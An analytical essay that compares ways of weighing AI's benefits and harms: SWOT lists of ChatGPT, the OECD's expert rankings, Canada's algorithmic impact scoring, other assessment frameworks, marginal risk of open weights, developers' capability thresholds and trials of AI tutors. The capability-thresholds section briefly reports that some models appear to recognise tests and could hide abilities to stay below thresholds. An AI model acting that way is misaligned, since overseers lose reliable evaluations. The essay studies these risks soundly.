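The evidence behind these entries varies a great deal, and readers cannot tell from the table alone which entries have solid support. To show that ChatGPT is fast, Farrokhnia and colleagues cited a study in which it wrote 300 to 500 words in under two minutes. Their evidence of bias included the experience of three university teachers who used ChatGPT for a week. For the claim that ChatGPT can vary its tone, they cited an article that lists ChatGPT as one of its authors.

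Some entries are now largely out of date. In early 2023, ChatGPT had no access to the internet, knew little about events after 2021 and sometimes invented references. Later versions can search the web. The claim that ChatGPT was poor at analytical thinking is also dated, since models can now finish long software tasks.

The table has 8 favourable entries and 9 unfavourable ones, but several overlap. Discrimination in the classroom is largely a result of bias in the system, a poor grasp of context is hard to separate from a lack of deep understanding, and cheating overlaps with plagiarism. Merging these three pairs leaves 6 unfavourable entries, and merging personalised answers with personalised learning leaves 7 favourable ones. The favourable entries then outnumber the unfavourable ones, although nothing about ChatGPT has changed. Because the result depends on how entries are grouped, there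 is good reason not to base a verdict on the count, and Farrokhnia and colleagues did not do so.

### The same feature under opposite headings

Farrokhnia and colleagues listed ChatGPT's quick written answers as both good and bad for learning. Under opportunities, they argued that students who spend less time searching can spend more time reading and reflecting. Under threats, they warned that students who get answers easily may lose the motivation to do their own research and reach their own conclusions. Which argument is right depends on how students use the time they save.

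Grading also appears as both an opportunity, because automating it would save teachers time, and a threat, because ChatGPT may lack the background knowledge to grade essays accurately. An assessor could combine the two by asking how much accuracy a school would lose for each hour of teachers' time it saved.

People can disagree about whether a finding is a strength or a weakness. In February 2023, Farrokhnia and colleagues asked ChatGPT for feedback on an essay about video games for children. ChatGPT gave more praise or more criticism depending on which the prompt invited. They treated this as personalised support, but cautioned teachers to choose their prompts carefully. A sceptic could list the same result as a weakness, because a student who wants praise can ask for it.

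Several of the threats that Farrokhnia and colleagues attributed to ChatGPT's weaknesses come from its strengths. Students cheat with ChatGPT because it writes well enough to pass, and they come to depend on it because it is convenient. A better model might understand each student's situation more fully but also make cheating more tempting. This matters for any list about advanced AI, because correcting a weakness can reduce one threat and increase another.

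The University of Hong Kong (HKU) has published a SWOT analysis of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. HKU lists a lack of inherent understanding, dependence on the quality of training data, and a lack of creativity as weaknesses, and all three resemble entries in the earlier study by Farrokhnia and colleagues. The two analyses differ on accuracy. HKU counts "error reduction" as a strength, while Farrokhnia and colleagues count ChatGPT's difficulty in judging its own answers as a weakness. Both could be right about different tasks. A program that checks thousands of invoices may make fewer mistakes than a tired clerk, while a chatbot may still invent a source for an essay.

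The lists also compare AI with different alternatives under different headings. HKU compares AI's speed with that of people. Farrokhnia and colleagues judged ChatGPT's strengths largely against other chatbots and search engines, and its weaknesses against people. They wrote, for example, that its answers seemed more credible than those of similar AI tools, but that it lacked the human ability to assess the credibility of its training data. A student choosing between ChatGPT and a search engine needs to know how those two compare, whereas a university that wants to replace human markers needs a comparison with people.

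### Counting mentions

Another way to build a list is to collect everything researchers have written about and sort it. *The Transformation Risk-Benefit Model of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts benefits into eight fields: societal, economic, ethical, political and legal, environmental, data, technological, and organisational. These cover every PESTLE category, including the political one missing from Aithal's issues for a business model, and add ethical, data, and organisational fields.

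*The Transformation Risk-Benefit Model of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the scale of AI's benefits by citing an analysis in which AI could help with 134 (79%) of the targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. That percentage measures how widely AI might help, but not how much. A tool that slightly improved crop forecasts would count as much as one that ended hunger. The percentage also leaves out any targets that AI might make harder to reach.

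*Responsible AI* (2026), a synthesis that deals mainly with companies, goes further and reports each group of effects' share of the "codes", the labels that researchers attach to passages so that they can group similar ones. Operational benefits, such as automation and lower costs, make up 38% of the benefit codes, strategic benefits 35%, and benefits to relationships with customers, partners and employees 27%. Technical problems make up 32% of the risk codes and organisational ones 28%.

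These shares reflect how often the literature discusses a subject, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. Researchers write about bias partly because they can measure it in existing systems. They cannot measure a permanent loss of human control before it happens, so it could have a tiny share of the codes and still be the largest harm on the list.

Unlike most lists, *Responsible AI* gives figures for some benefits, including productivity gains of 15–40% from automating processes and error reductions of 25–50%. It also reports a "decision improvement" of 20–35%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a 20% better decision. Even the clearer figures don't show whether society benefits, because a company's higher productivity may come from employing fewer people.

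*Particip-AI* (2024) provides a framework for surveying the public about future uses of AI. Its categories of benefit include companionship, help with social interaction, personal growth and less mundane work. An economist might omit companionship because it has no obvious price, even though it might be the most important benefit to someone who is lonely.

*Particip-AI* also covers the benefits of not developing an application, which makes people think about the alternative that most lists leave unstated. Anyone adding up the entries could count the same effect twice, though. For example, "people see less of their friends" could be listed as a harm of developing an AI companion, and "people keep seeing their friends" as a benefit of not developing it.

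### How the OECD chose its priorities

The most elaborate of these lists comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Its November 2024 report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, presents ten priority risks, ten priority benefits and ten policy priorities. The report draws on the work of an expert group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The group had more than 65 members by June 2024.

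The OECD compiled a list of 131 items from its own research, earlier discussions and the experts' suggestions. The list contained 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions, according to the OECD (2024) summary of the group's September 2023 meeting. The OECD then asked the experts to score the items from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability.

The experts rated each item's importance by how much governments should focus on it, considering both the size and probability of its effects. A score of 10 meant that it was the most important issue of all. Because a single number combines size and probability, a score of 8 could describe a fairly bad outcome that is almost certain or a terrible one that is unlikely. Adding up the scores would not show whether AI does more good than harm, because the question was about government attention and an expert might reasonably give a low score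 to a large benefit that companies will deliver without help.

Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. A score of 0 meant that governments could do nothing useful, and a score of 10 meant that they could almost certainly prevent nearly all of a harm or fully secure a benefit. ABCD analysis has no equivalent score, although this information is valuable to governments. Some experts worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, when it means only that the problem is hard to solve.

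The OECD also calculated how far the experts disagreed about each item, which other list-makers could easily do too. Suppose ten experts all give one risk a 6, while five of them give another risk a 2 and the other five give it a 10. Both risks average 6, but only the second needs a discussion about why the experts disagree.

The OECD described good and bad futures using the items that ranked in the top 20% for importance and also in the top half for actionability. This is a sensible way to choose subjects for policy, but it would be a mistake to judge AI by the same selection. The selection would leave out a catastrophe that governments could do little about, even though that catastrophe would still count against AI.

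In the early scores from September 2023, the experts rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits, though some of them suspected that people favour subjects they already know, such as AI safety. The OECD (2024) summary of the June 2024 meeting gives totals of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, from which the OECD's report selected ten of each. The report therefore includes roughly the top half of the benefits and the top quarter of the risks. The equal numbers of benefits and risks result from this format and are not a finding about AI.

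### The ten benefits and ten risks

OECD's *AI's potential futures*, an article about the report, explains the chosen items. The first four rows of the table below pair opposites, and the remaining rows are in no particular order.

| Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|
| Less poverty and inequality | Greater inequality |
| Better production and distribution of information | Manipulation and disinformation |
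| Empowered citizens and civil society | Invasive surveillance |
| Transparent and accountable institutions | Opaque systems that weaken accountability |
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Economic growth and productivity | Races between companies or countries |
| Progress on global challenges such as climate change | AI systems with misaligned objectives |
| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power |
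| Better healthcare and education | Disasters in critical systems |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up |

Lower inequality can be listed as a benefit and higher inequality as a harm without contradiction, because AI could reduce inequality in one country and increase it in another. In the OECD article, the fall in poverty depends on people sharing the gains widely. Even if two people agree completely about what the technology can do, one who expects governments to tax and redistribute the gains will list lower inequality as a benefit, while one who doesn't will list higher inequality as a harm.

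Some entries cover effects of very different sizes. The article's estimates for economic growth range from a 1–7% rise in global income by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades. Its entry on misaligned objectives, meaning aims that differ from what people intended, gives the example of a hiring system that repeats past discrimination, but also covers "possible catastrophic consequences". A single weight for either entry would have to average effects that have little in common.

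The risks also include both causes and harms. A race between companies harms no one directly, but it can lead to poor testing, which can lead to a disaster. If a badly tested AI system cut off a city's electricity, the blackout might belong under racing, misaligned objectives, disasters in critical systems and the government's failure to keep up. Counting it under all four would make one event look like four harms.

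Job loss, one of the most common worries about AI, is missing from the ten risks, although better jobs are among the benefits. Elsewhere, the article recommends preparing workers for disruption and says that policymakers could think more about highly advanced AI that changes wages and employment.

A harm to society can look like a benefit to a company's managers. *Responsible AI* lists barriers to entry, which make it harder for new competitors to join a market, among the strategic benefits of AI. The OECD lists the concentration of power among the risks, and both entries can describe the same large firm.

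At the September 2023 meeting, the experts seemed to agree on one policy judgement, that a complete ban on advanced AI would be harmful and that more controlled release might be beneficial. They reached it through discussion, without adding up their scores.

The members agreed less about how seriously to take artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at or above human level in a wide range of settings. In June 2024 several wanted to study what would happen if it arrived by 2027 or sooner, while others thought it already received too much attention. One suggested prioritising the risks with the best empirical support and the greatest impact. That would keep speculation off the list but favour harms that have already happened over those that only more capable systems could cause.

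### From an entry to a verdict

To reach a verdict from any of these lists, an assessor would need to add the probability and size of each benefit and harm, a baseline, the connections between entries and a rule for combining them. This takes considerable work even for a single benefit such as personalised learning. Farrokhnia and colleagues proposed comparing ChatGPT's feedback with feedback from teachers and other students, which would supply a baseline and a measurable effect. Trials of AI tutors have since begun to measure such effects.

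The connections between entries are harder to deal with. In an invented example, a school expects a chatbot to raise average exam marks by 3 points if students use it to practise, and to lower them by 5 if they use it to avoid thinking. If the school grades essays written at home, it estimates a 60% chance of the bad outcome, so the expected change is (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 5) = −1.8 points. If it grades supervised work instead, it estimates a 20% chance, and the expected change is (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 5) = +1.4 points. Whether the chatbot belongs under benefits or harms therefore depends on which work the school grades, and that may not be on the list.

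Even then, the school needs a rule for deciding. It might accept the chatbot if the average mark rises, or only if the weakest students do no worse. According to the OECD (2025) summary of a November 2024 expert discussion on limits for advanced AI, some experts drew a related distinction between the level of risk, which researchers can study, and the amount of risk people should tolerate, which is a question of values. An importance score from 0 to 10 mixes the research question with the question of values.

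Farrokhnia and colleagues reached a recommendation by ruling out alternatives rather than by weighing the four columns. They considered banning ChatGPT, setting tasks meant to outwit students, relying on software that detects AI-written text, and ignoring the problem. They rejected bans because earlier attempts to keep new technology out of universities had failed, and detection because AI would improve faster than the detectors. They recommended adapting courses and exams to use ChatGPT while limiting the harm. This is a reasonable argument about what universities can enforce, and it would hold even if the harms outweighed the benefits.

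### Lists as exploratory work

These lists were arguably never meant to settle the matter. Aithal called the study of super-intelligent machines exploratory research. Farrokhnia and colleagues acknowledged that a SWOT analysis does little to show which issues matter most, and recommended interviewing experts to weight them. The purpose of exploratory work is to find questions, so it would be unfair to reject it for lacking probabilities that nobody had yet estimated.

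That defence implies that a list should be judged by what it leaves out and by whether its entries lead to questions that somebody can answer. The SWOT analysis of ChatGPT does well on the second criterion, because its conflicting entries on learning raise a question that researchers can test in classrooms, and it suggests several experiments. A list made largely from search results and chatbot answers does less well on the first, because it is likely to miss whatever few people have discussed. Comparing lists from different sources helps to find such omissions, as the public's interest in companionship and the absence of job loss from the OECD's list both suggest.

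The defence applies to searching for questions, but not to any advice that comes with the search. The method cannot support a government's decision to restrict AI on the grounds that one list had more harms than benefits. After compiling its own list, the OECD used the survey results to develop scenarios, and it reported in June 2024 that it was preparing a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind. The exercise was meant to estimate the probabilities of the benefits and risks the experts had identified, and to compare the experts' estimates with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. At the November 2024 meeting, one expert suggested publishing the full spread of opinions when the group disagreed, instead of seeking a consensus.

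## Impact assessments and release frameworks

Governments and standards bodies have designed impact assessments for decisions about particular AI systems, such as whether a benefits office should start using a program. A general list of AI's effects is little help with such decisions. AI companies have written release frameworks for their own models. Most of these procedures grade the harms but only describe the benefits, so they are more useful for deciding how carefully to use a system than for judging whether society gains from it.

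### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It covers programs that advise officials or replace them, but not a chatbot that a civil servant uses to edit a speech.

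The department answers an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final results. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that keep risks under control. The examples in the table come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

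| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what officials must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Could fraudsters exploit the system? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a fallback if it breaks down? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is it secret or hard to explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does it concern health, benefits, immigration or policing? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How badly could it affect rights, health or income, and for how long? |
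| Data | 16 | 55 | Does it use personal information? |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did the department consult the people most affected? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Can clients challenge a decision? |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The points for the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score. The mitigation score matters only if it reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points:

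- below 80%, current score = raw impact score
- at 80% or above, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score

The current score, as a percentage of 169, then places the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. The human roles and approvals below follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft that preceded the June 2025 amendments. The numbers of reviewers come from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

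| Level | Score | Who decides | Expert review before launch | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
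| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the draft requires departments to tell clients that they use an automated system, publish an explanation of how it works, and train their staff. From Level II upwards, they must also study the effects on different groups and give individual reasons to anyone refused a benefit or service. At Levels III and IV, the training must cover the technology itself and be repeated.

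### A worked example

Suppose a department wants a program to approve or refuse applications for a disability benefit. The department's answers score 12 points for the project, 7 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 27 for impact and 32 for data, for a raw impact score of 92. The mitigation score is 60, or 78% of the maximum, which is too low for a deduction. The current score is therefore 92 ÷ 169, or 54%, which puts the program at Level III, so a person must make every final decision.

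The department then earns two more mitigation points, perhaps by publishing its procedure for checking data quality. Its mitigation score rises to 62, just over 80%, and the current score falls to 0.85 × 92 = 78.2, or 46%. The system drops to Level II and may now refuse applicants without a person making the decision. Publishing the procedure helps outside critics, but it is a weak reason to remove the official who might have noticed a mistake.

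Public Services and Procurement Canada received this deduction for one of its systems. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, it reported a raw score of 54 and a current score of 46, which put the system at Level II.

Because the deduction is all-or-nothing, a department gets no credit for its first 61 mitigation points and a large reward for the next one. Consultation is worth so few points that a department could skip it, earn full marks for everything else, and still reach 87%. Adding up the risk points causes the same problem as in other simple scoring methods. A system with the maximum scores for impact and decision would get only 60 points, or 36%, from those two areas, and would need substantial points from others, such as data, before the rules required a person to make the final decision.

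The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has not investigated a danger can score lower than one that has found it. A few questions, such as those on bias in the training data, let officials answer "unsure" and explain why, which is a better approach.

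Peer review should catch some of these errors. Reviewers check the answers against the available evidence, confirm the impact level and stop if they find discrepancies the department hasn't resolved. The Government of Canada expects reviewers to have at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent, and to declare conflicts of interest. But Level I systems need no review, so a department that understates its risks enough to reach Level I also avoids this check.

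### What the score leaves out

Canadian officials do have to describe the positive effects they expect for clients and for society, the trade-offs they considered, and the non-automated alternatives. They also report the service's current performance, how they expect the system to change it, and what would happen without the system. These answers provide much of the baseline that an ABCD table lacks. Officials must also consider whether people could be harmed because the department does not apply the system to them.

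A system's benefits do not lower its score. A program that gets money to disabled people months sooner can receive the same level as one that saves the department some postage. That makes sense if the only purpose of the level is to choose safeguards, because a very useful system can still treat people unfairly. But the level does not show whether the system is worth having. Even Level IV does not prohibit a system, and the ministers who approve it must weigh the benefits themselves.

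Much can depend on details that an impact level cannot express. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers the Claim Summary Tool, which uses AI to summarise the medical and service records in applications for disability benefits. According to the department, an employee may approve a claim from the summary alone, but must read the whole file before making a final decision if the summary does not support approval. A summary that omits an important injury is therefore unlikely to cause a wrongful refusal, although one that invents an injury could cause a wrongful payment. An assessor should give the department credit for placing most of the risk of error on itself rather than on veterans.

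### Four other procedures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives benefits a more formal place in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). In the "Map" part of the framework, an organisation documents the system's potential benefits and costs, including non-monetary costs from errors, and estimates the likelihood and size of each beneficial or harmful impact. In the "Manage" part, it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. NIST provides no formula and lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk, but it advises stopping development and deployment where risks are unacceptable, for instance where severe harm is already occurring. The framework's main weakness is that a bank, for example, can count lower staff costs as a benefit without assessing the effects on staff.

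The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) focuses more on people outside the organisation. It gives guidance on assessing how a system affects individuals, groups and societies, and covers both reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms. Organisations set their own thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses and examine a system more closely if it crosses one. Because the standard is guidance, it cannot compel a company to abandon a harmful product.

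The EU AI Act is narrower. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, when they deploy certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national authority, but do not need its approval. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, regardless of any assessment.

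European organisations do not have to carry out this assessment yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but on 16 June the European Parliament approved a delay to major high-risk obligations. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that the vote followed sustained industry pressure and concern that official guidance would be late. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the changes on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* also places several of the amended deadlines in 2027 and 2028. Until then, a welfare office may still need a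 narrower data protection impact assessment under older privacy law.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a legally non-binding method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors first consider the context in which people will use the system, engage with those it may affect, and then judge possible harms to human rights, democracy and the rule of law by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Their mitigation plan should avoid a harm if possible, and otherwise reduce it, repair it or compensate the victims. HUDERIA gives consultation more weight than the Canadian score does, by making engagement with affected people a stage of the method instead of a small source of points.

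| Procedure | Legal position, late 2026 | Are benefits counted? | Who is consulted? | What does a bad result trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Compulsory for federal departments | Described but not scored | Officials, outside groups and clients, though a department may explain why it did not consult clients | Stricter duties and more senior approval |
| NIST | Voluntary | Yes, alongside costs | Experts, users and affected communities, as the organisation sees fit | A decision on whether to proceed |
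| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Yes, alongside harms | Interested parties chosen by the organisation | Closer scrutiny and measures against harm |
| EU AI Act | Postponed | No requirement | Affected groups and experts, encouraged but not compulsory | Planned safeguards and notice to an authority |
| HUDERIA | Not binding | Focuses on harms | Affected people, as a stage of the method | A mitigation plan |

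None of the five sets a level of harm at which every organisation must reject a system. A government that wants such a limit has to write it into law separately, as the EU did with its list of banned practices.

### Marginal risk

Assessing a general-purpose model is harder than assessing a benefits program because nobody knows all the uses people will find for it. The problem is worst for open models, whose developers let anyone download the "weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that releases the weights cannot recall them or see what people do with them. But releasing them also lets outside researchers study the model and small companies adapt it without depending on a large one.

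Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant quantity for such models is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
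3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal money or passwords, shows why the order of the steps matters. At the first step, an AI model's ability to write a convincing email sounds alarming. But criminals could already write such emails, and email filters and browsers already block many attacks. Better-written emails add little risk if writing them was never the difficult part. By contrast, open image models made fake sexual images much easier to produce, and the victims have few defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that the studies available at the time were insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

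Marginal risk also depends on what the assessor includes in the baseline. In an invented example, criminals carry out 100 successful frauds a month without AI, 130 when only closed models are available, and 140 after a company releases an open one. The open model adds 10 frauds a month to a world that already has closed models, and the company should use that figure when deciding whether to release it. A parliament considering rules for all AI models should use the full increase of 40.

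*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights relative to closed models and existing technology. It covered public safety, competition, research and international relations. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act. That was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but the NTIA did not quantify how much extra risk would be too much.

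Developers have since used experiments to measure marginal risk. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The retrained model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it only slightly exceeded existing open models. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the models. Other researchers run "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without a model. If 10% of participants succeed using the internet alone and 25% succeed using both the internet and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

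Small increases in risk can compound, however. If every new open model makes an attack 10% more likely than the previous one did, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely after ten releases. A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will miss this cumulative increase, so it should also compare the risk with that at a fixed date, such as the year before the first release.

The evidence behind the NTIA's caution has also changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which summarises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and other developers are close to releasing similarly capable models with open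 weights. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards fairly easily. The marginal risk of releasing the weights may therefore be large even when the capability is no longer new.

### Capability thresholds

Companies have adopted thresholds that tie safeguards for their most advanced models to particular abilities. A company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then defines the ability that would make this substantially more likely, and tests its models for that ability. A model that reaches the threshold needs specified safeguards before release, and sometimes before the company develops it further.

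The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. This threshold measures marginal risk because it compares that help with what the novice could already do. A model reaches "Critical" if it could, for example, help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and for a "Critical" model it also requires them during development.

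These thresholds are only as reliable as the tests. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. A model that hides an ability could score below a threshold that its true ability meets. If a test cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it is safer to treat the model as having it.

Most published frameworks do not let a company use expected benefits to offset a dangerous ability. Meta was more open to this in 2025, when it said it would consider both benefits and risks in deciding how to develop and release advanced models.

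Developers now give competitors' conduct more weight in their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind notes in its framework, also revised in 2025, that its safeguards protect society effectively only if other developers adopt similar ones.

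In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind and separated the measures the company would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

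That argument is partly convincing, since a pause by one company might only move its customers to a rival. But every developer can make the same argument by citing the others. OpenAI's condition about overall risk helps only if someone outside the company can check its judgement.

### Should benefits affect a safety threshold?

One argument for leaving benefits out of release decisions is that the company estimating them earns money from the release, and few outsiders can check its figure. Suppose that a company could release a model now or wait a year for better safeguards. It estimates that releasing now would save 2,000 lives through faster medical research but add a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the company releases the model. If an independent estimate put the benefit at 900 lives, the same comparison would favor waiting.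 A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 on the added risk would rule out the release whichever estimate was right.

A fixed limit also protects people who never agreed to the risk. Those who would die in an attack may not be the patients who receive the new medicines, and most of the medicines would still arrive a year later. Setting the limit in advance makes it easier to enforce, because a company under commercial pressure cannot avoid it by citing new benefits.

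But the same limit would block a release that saved 200,000 lives at the same risk, and few people would think that was obviously right. Delay can also leave people exposed to the danger the limit is meant to reduce. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI abilities have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders who get such a model early can repair these flaws before attackers exploit them. Anyone who sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 instead of zero has also already decided that the benefits of AI are worth some risk.

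It is probably best to consider benefits when setting the risk limit but not when applying it. In a related proposal, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use explicit limits on risk to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for individual decisions. If a public body set the limits after an open debate about benefits, a company could not reopen that debate each time it wanted to sell a product. The company could still give defenders early access to a model that was too dangerous for everyone else.

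### Effects of many systems together

An accurate review of one system can miss a harm caused by several systems together. Suppose that three departments each run a benefit program using AI that wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants. If the three systems make unrelated mistakes, about 1 in 8,000 people who qualify and apply for all three benefits will be refused all of them. If the departments bought the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the figure could be as high as 1 in 20. Each department's assessment would show a 5% error rate in both cases.

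Assessors need information from outside their own project to spot weaknesses shared by systems that use the same model. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes an early version of a public register of federal AI systems, which officials compiled partly from published impact assessments. If the register recorded which model each system used, researchers could look for departments that share weaknesses. The register would still not cover banks and employers that might be using the same model.

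Casper and Mindermann treat the assessment of downstream impact, meaning what happens after people start using AI, as its own research field. The priorities they connect with it include uplift studies with practical limits on unacceptable risk, and measurements of how often AI-generated sexual abuse material appears and how it affects children. For mental health, they recommend real-world trials that expand cautiously in stages, as clinical trials do. They also want better monitoring of groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because agents can cause harm together that testing each one alone would miss.

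These proposals concentrate on harm. Researchers could use a graduated rollout to measure benefits just as well, by comparing people who already have a system with those still waiting for it. If a chatbot made some lonely users more dependent and helped others to find treatment, researchers could count both effects in the same trial.

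## Measured effects of AI already in use

Researchers have begun to run randomised trials of effects that appear on most lists of AI's benefits and harms. Large experiments have now tested personalised learning, a standard benefit, and the manipulation of opinion, a standard harm. Economic growth is harder to test because researchers cannot give AI to only half of an economy, so economists compare the real economy with a simulated one.

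### Three trials of AI tutors

The SWOT analysis of ChatGPT listed personalised learning as an opportunity, and figures that seem to support this are easy to find. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. Barshay (2026) reported in *Same researcher, opposite results* that those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But keener students may have practised more, and they might have scored higher even without Goblins. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning access to the tutor by chance.

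A standard deviation measures how much students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to a position ahead of about 60% of the others.

Google and its partner Fab AI found a gain of that size in Sierra Leone. Their report *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. Half of the classrooms used the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature for eight weeks. Teachers in those classrooms built about half of their maths lessons around it. They introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and led a class discussion afterwards. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons, although their teachers had received the same training.

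Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. Stronger students gained more. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Because the tablets, computers and new lesson format arrived together with Gemini, the trial cannot isolate the AI's contribution.

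In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a longer trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Over two school years, they randomly chose grades whose weaker students would use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year compared with the usual remedial teaching, which often included other software. Earlier research would predict about the same gain from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

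Nearly all students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, preferred to emphasise 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That figure is relevant to a school that can keep students in the program, but it measures the effect of the whole package rather than the tutor alone.

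A small effect can be good value. The program cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars for a gain of around 0.3 standard deviations. If human tutoring costs $3,000, each 0.1 standard deviations costs $1,000, compared with about $20 for the program. A school that needs a large improvement for a few struggling students may still prefer the human tutor.

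The third trial tested an AI study assistant built by the University of Maryland, which wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, and followed 2,379 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

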